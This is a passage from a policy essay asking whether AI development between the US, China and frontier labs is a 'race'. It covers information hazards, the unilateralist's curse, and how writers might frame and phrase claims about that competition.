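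A numerical example illustrates her argument. Suppose a country values its own success with AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. If the country rushes, it wins, but its AI has only a 50% chance of working safely, so rushing is worth 0.5. If it holds back, a careful rival wins with an AI that has a 90% chance of working safely. Holding back is then better if the country values the rival's success at more than about 0.56. But if the rival is as reckless as the country would have been, holding back is worth at most 0.5, so the country loses nothing by rushing.

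So a great deal depends on how careful the rival would be. Amodei, quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), expects Chinese projects to be careless and to run the alignment risks (the risks of building AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend) that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Someone who believes both things has a strong reason not to fall behind.

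Some evidence counts against the first of these beliefs. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that China launched a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes in early 2025 and proposed international cooperation on safety. But these announcements don't show how carefully Chinese laboratories test their models. On the second belief, Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to "lead in AI". Building drones takes factories, minerals and energy as well as AI, and the country with the best model may not have the most of those.

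In response to the danger of rushing, Aschenbrenner wrote that America could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to make AI safe. This is the best argument for speed, because it treats speed as a way to gain time for caution. Amodei similarly proposed in September 2026 that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over China.

For the plan to work, the leader has to build a lead and then use it. Rendall and colleagues doubted that Washington would use it, given how little concern the Trump administration had shown about alignment. Building the lead may be just as hard. As *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out, a bet that looks profitable in isolation can become a losing one when rivals react. If China speeds up in response to the United States, both countries may move faster with the same gap between them.

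Sarah Kreps, a Cornell scholar, makes a different case for speed in her essay "Racing toward clarity", arguing that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. The essay appears in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), whose contributors debate whether the greater danger lies in the race or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. If the ambiguous period is more dangerous, that is a reason to get through it quickly.

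That would give everyone, including China, a reason to hurry, but only if AGI brought clarity. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would. AI is harder to count than missiles and planes, and even experts often misjudge what a system can do. Better intelligence gathering, rather than faster missile production, cleared up the missile gap.

### The companies

The leading AI companies come closest to being in a race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes them as "in an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei (2026), whose plan Karpf was criticising, likewise calls the commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

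It is less clear that any of the companies can win for good. Anthropic once told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. So far the leader has kept changing. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data showing that the most-used model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Karpf wrote that by September 2026 Anthropic was beating OpenAI "at its own game". But a company can still profit from being ahead while it is raising money or signing up customers, even if its lead doesn't last.

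Each company therefore gains commercially from speed and may lose business if it slows down alone. Amodei's three-step plan reflects this. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of development, which he thinks will need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. He hopes a leading company can also pull others towards safer practices, which he calls a "race to the top", but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

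If American companies are mainly racing each other, Washington could slow them down by as much as their lead over China without Beijing's agreement. If China trails substantially, as Bessent claims, that slowdown could be large, so officials who say China is far behind are strengthening the case for caution, even if they don't intend to. The Asia Society's evidence suggests a much smaller lead, because a batch of Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the best American ones.

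### AI in the wider economy

China does compete hard to put AI to use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* contrasts this with the American obsession with AGI. Chan told Transformer that Chinese developers were racing to make AI more efficient, get it adopted and build it into physical products.

Most of this competition has no single winner. A Chinese hospital that adopts AI does not leave an American one worse off. Exports are an exception, because a foreign government that builds its services on Chinese models may not buy American ones. The White House argued in its AI Action Plan that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards, an advantage that could last for years. Arbel and Tokson are more doubtful that dominance would last, since customers can switch models fairly easily.

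The fastest adopter does not always do best, either. According to the Asia Society, the Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as American ones, and some small models that run on an iPhone perform about as well as the best models of a year earlier. A business that waits a year gets similar performance for far less money. But it also loses a year of use, so whether waiting makes sense depends on how much it would have gained in that time.

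### Facts, words and values

Some of the argument is only about the word "race". Arbel and Tokson say that AI competition isn't a race because it has no finish line, but the nuclear arms race is called a race and had none either. The Lowy Institute writer who would rather "win the AI future" than win a race still describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit". ÓhÉigeartaigh and Loke call rivalry between America and China inevitable for now. They could agree with Burgum that the two countries compete over AI and still object to his calling it an arms race.

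The disputes about China's aims and how long a lead would last are factual. So far, the public evidence supports ÓhÉigeartaigh's view of Beijing's aims, although a Chinese programme to pool the country's computing power would quickly change that. How long a lead would last is much more uncertain, and the faster AI improves itself, the more seriously one has to take Aschenbrenner's view.

Deciding how much risk of disaster to accept to prevent a Chinese victory is partly a question of values. Two people could agree on every fact about China's plans and still accept different levels of risk, if only one of them thinks living under Chinese dominance would be almost as bad as the disaster.

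## How writers should discuss competition over AI

People who disagree about whether AI development is a race still have to find words for it. The caution that spread after 2018 comes in several strengths, and an objection to one version may not touch another. In order of increasing strength, a cautious writer might follow any of these norms:

1. Don't say there is a race without evidence of one.
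2. Say who is competing, for what, and how you know.
3. Avoid the word "race", even where it fits.
4. Don't publicise the strategic value of AGI at all.

### Who has stated or followed them

Writers seldom state these norms as rules, so the record is incomplete. The nearest thing to official guidance comes from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. Around 2017 it published *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Brundage warned that people could make an arms race more likely by promoting AI as a source of advantage over rivals "without sufficiently discussing the importance of cooperation".

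Brundage didn't tell anyone to hide the strategic value of AI. In his reading list, he described Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which discusses decisive strategic advantage, as essential. He also worried that sensationalist or low-quality work could discredit the field, which is a good reason to have evidence before announcing a race.

A version of the warning still appeared in 2023 in 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, which listed talking about AI's risks in a way that "ratchets up geopolitical tensions" among the ways to do harm by accident. The same article also used the phrase "AI arms race", giving reducing the risk of one as an aim of governance work. The organisation's current page on government jobs, *AI policy in the US government*, has a shorter list of accidental harms that doesn't mention races or tensions, though that may only be because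 it covers fewer kinds of work. Both lists warn against implying that risks are under control when they aren't, a mistake someone could easily make by playing down a real race.

Careful authors say who is competing and for what, though nobody seems to have written this down as a norm. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) distinguished between keeping a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the dominant aim in American politics, and racing to superintelligence. They argued that the United States could keep its lead without joining that race. They explained that they weren't writing about AGI because a country might gain more from spreading AGI through its economy than from developing it first.

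People who avoid the word "race" while believing that it fits are harder to find. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the Paris AI summit, come closest. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, they reject race framing altogether and want AI policy to focus on public benefit. But they may think the framing doesn't fit, in which case they need no norm to avoid it.

There is even less evidence of a norm against discussing the competition at all. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh themselves recommended better stories, not silence. People who fully follow such a norm leave nothing to cite, so it may have been more common in private than the record suggests. The norm looks like an informal attitude among some people who worry about AI, not any organisation's policy.

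### Why anyone would keep quiet

The argument for silence starts with the attention hazard, which Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as the risk of drawing notice to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Someone looking for a weapon has a vast number of options, and experts who keep discussing one of them shorten the search. For example, a defence ministry that could spend its money on submarines, satellites or missiles may invest in AGI instead if the best-informed people keep writing that it would beat all of these.

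People who warn about AI usually say both that it could be extremely powerful and that building it in a hurry could be disastrous. The power is easier to grasp than the danger, so a listener may take in only the first point and conclude that their own country had better build it first.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives a reason not to leave such decisions to each writer's own judgement. Suppose several well-meaning people are each deciding whether to publish the same idea about how AGI could win wars. Each estimates, with some random error, what publication would be worth to the world, and publishes if the estimate is positive. The idea gets out if even one of them is too optimistic, so the least cautious person in effect decides for everybody, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

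If the true value of publishing an idea is *V*, and each person's error in estimating it is independent with cumulative distribution *F*, the chance that at least one of *N* people publishes is 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*. If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, the chance is 16% with one person, about 50% with four, and 97% with twenty.

Bostrom and colleagues advise people to be warier when more of them could act. Before publishing, each should imagine that all the others have considered the idea and decided against it, because one person's decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of the model, four people do best if each publishes only when they estimate the value of publishing at above 1, rather than above 0. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* gives similar advice and says that AI policy and strategy may be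 the riskiest field the organisation recommends. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* is stricter and tells readers to avoid acting alone even when they think it is justified.

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which, as Bostrom and colleagues tell it, set off Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having decided that he had overestimated the German threat that led him to speak. However, other physicists were making the same discovery, so he could hardly have kept it secret for long.

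The model also assumes that everyone wants the common good. The people who talk up AGI include executives seeking investment and officials seeking budgets, who have little reason to adopt a remedy meant for altruists. If only conscientious people keep quiet, the public will hear mostly from the others.

### What is left now that governments proclaim the race

Silence about an AI race can achieve much less now than it might have in 2014 or 2017. Under the unilateralist's curse, one person is enough to make an idea public, and this idea has been public for years. Bostrom was right that further discussion can make a public idea more salient, but one more essay adds very little to the attention that a president's speeches already bring.

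Some of the caution still makes sense. A government would learn much more from a detailed plan for using AI to disable a rival's nuclear forces than from the general claim that AI is powerful. The audience matters too. If most of Beijing's advisers still doubt that AGI is close, a famous American researcher who briefed them on its military value might change more minds there than in Washington, where everyone has already heard the argument.

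If writers stopped discussing an AI race now, their silence could even attract attention. Bostrom noted that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea can make it look valuable, and gave the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. In a more dangerous case, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, guessed that the research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

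### The objections to silence and euphemism

Silence is also bad for democracy. In the late 1970s the staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. They believed that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, and they accepted that the article might help other countries get the bomb. Publishing weapon designs is a bad example to follow, but their complaint about elites applies well to AI. If only officials and executives discuss what AGI is worth, the public will have no say in how much risk to take for it.

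Writers can't explain the danger of competition without mentioning the prize, because nobody can explain why a laboratory would skip a safety test without saying what it hopes to gain. A defender of silence can still argue that the public needs to hear about the danger, not the prize, when the subject is something like a laboratory's poor security.

Diplomats have a similar problem, since they can hardly restrain a race without naming it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its members to negotiate an end to "the nuclear arms race". Monocle reports that in 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to recommend ways of preventing an arms race in outer space. AI researchers use the word in the same way. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published an overview of catastrophic AI risks with two co-authors. "AI race" is one of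 its four main categories, alongside malicious use, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They use the term for a hazard that involves both armies and companies, and they recommend safety regulation and international coordination to reduce it.

One reply is that people can name a race they want to prevent without saying that it has begun, as the UN did. A treaty may not need the word. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit, whichever side is ahead. But somebody first had to convince governments that they needed a treaty, and that seems hard to do without describing the competition. Naming a race isn't enough to stop it, though. The superpowers kept adding warheads for many years after 1968.

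Writers also lose credibility when they avoid an accurate word. If an author believes that two companies are racing but writes that they are "pursuing parallel development", readers who notice will wonder what else the author has softened. Brundage's worry about discrediting the field applies to euphemism as much as to hype. "Competition" is often a fair substitute for "race", but it also describes ordinary business rivalry and doesn't convey that each side is hurrying because of the other, which is what makes an AI race dangerous.

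These objections are very strong arguments against staying silent about competition, and fairly strong ones against avoiding the word "race". They hardly affect the norms that writers should have evidence for their claims and be specific. Following those norms also helps when a minister asks whether a rival country is ahead, because the researcher can answer honestly by saying who is ahead, at what, and by how much.

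### Using race assumptions to argue against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* is a good example of what a norm of silence would have prevented. Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their own survival. They argue that anyone who believes these things should be afraid to race, for three reasons:

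- A nuclear power that expects a rival's superintelligence to defeat its deterrent has a reason to attack the rival's data centres before the project succeeds. The attack becomes unlikely only if that power doesn't understand the stakes, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman reply that ignorance of the stakes contradicts the assumptions, that nobody could hide such a large project, and that a rival with a chance of winning might win.
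- A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it.
- Whoever controlled the system would gain so much power at home that democratic checks would probably fail.

They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing no matter what the other does.

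Some invented payoffs show the difference. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each country, racing alone 3, racing together 2 and holding back alone 0. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better whenever *p* is above two thirds. But if racing alone is worth 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is better whatever *p* is.

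So in a trust dilemma, a false report that China is racing can push *p* below the threshold and start a race that neither side wanted. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's fear of rhetoric makes the most sense here, because in a prisoner's dilemma the countries would race whatever anyone said.

Inspections could raise *p* again. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about them because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to stay separate from the economy. That seems doubtful, since the companies working towards superintelligence also sell their models to the public. Their argument about war is also unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks China would never dare to attack American data centres. Still, their case starts from premises that believers in the race accept, unlike a hopeful story about AI for the global good, and they couldn't have made it without discussing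 the military value of superintelligence at length.

### Other comparisons

Verity Harding, who directs the Cambridge project behind the 2026 anthology and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, accepts that countries will compete over AI but wants a different comparison. Computer Weekly reports that she told policymakers to look to the space race because it shows how diplomacy can turn a high-stakes rivalry into a framework of rules. History gives her some support, since the Americans and Soviets agreed the Outer Space Treaty two years before the first Moon landing, while they were still competing, and neither had to give up trying to reach the Moon. But the treaty left a good deal of military activity in space legal.

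Other critics also object that space race language makes technology look like a zero-sum game, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and favours prestigious technology over social problems. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* says the original contest led to the treaty, but warns that a story with clear winners and losers amplifies the fear of being left behind. Most people probably remember the space race as a contest to reach the Moon, which one side won, so Harding's comparison might work well with diplomats but badly in a headline.

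Martha Lane Fox, a British peer and technology entrepreneur, prefers to compare AI with aviation, an industry that tests and reviews every new tool and treats safety as inseparable from innovation. This comparison doesn't imply that someone must win, although airlines compete hard. But the aviation industry learned much of what it knows from crashes, and people who fear AGI think its first serious accident might be too big to learn from.

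A writer can also convey urgency without describing a race. Taro Kono uses Japan's experience to warn that middle-sized powers lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, thinks the arms race metaphor harms such countries because it makes an interest in AI look like choosing sides.

Kerry McInerney, another Cambridge researcher, argues separately that American talk of an AI arms race is racialised and draws on old "Yellow Peril" fears of China. Evidence about Beijing's plans doesn't answer her objection, because an accurate claim can still feed prejudice. Chinese researchers abroad may suffer much of the harm. 80,000 Hours notes that American authorities have increased their scrutiny of these researchers' backgrounds, though ordinary security concerns could explain some of that. Being specific helps a little, because "the Chinese government"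 or "DeepSeek" is fairer and more informative than "the Chinese".

### Rewriting a sentence

"The US and China are racing to AGI, and the winner will dominate the world" is a short sentence with a lot of claims in it:

1. The United States and China each act as a single competitor, not as a collection of companies and ministries with different aims.
2. Both want AGI in particular, not just better AI.
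3. Each is hurrying because of the other.
4. AGI is a definite point, so people could tell who reached it first.
5. The first to reach it would stay ahead for long enough to use the lead.
6. The lead would give the winner power over every other country, including those with nuclear weapons.
7. The winner would stay in control of its own AI.

An author who thinks the race is real could write:

> American companies and some Chinese ones, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, are trying to build AGI, and each has reason to hurry because of the others. I expect Beijing to fully back the Chinese companies, if it doesn't already. If AI then improved very quickly, a lead of a few months could give one government military power over the other, provided it could control the AI.

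An author who doubts it could write:

> American companies are racing each other to build AGI, and some Chinese companies have the same goal. The US government calls this a race with China, but China's published plans are mostly about using AI in industry, and there is no public sign of a state project to reach AGI first. Nobody knows whether the first country to build it would stay ahead for long.

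The two authors agree about the companies but disagree about what Beijing will do and how much a short lead would matter, and a reader can see which parts are forecasts. Both versions are much longer than the original, which is a drawback in a speech or a headline. An editor with little space could write the less exciting but true "US and Chinese firms compete to build AGI".
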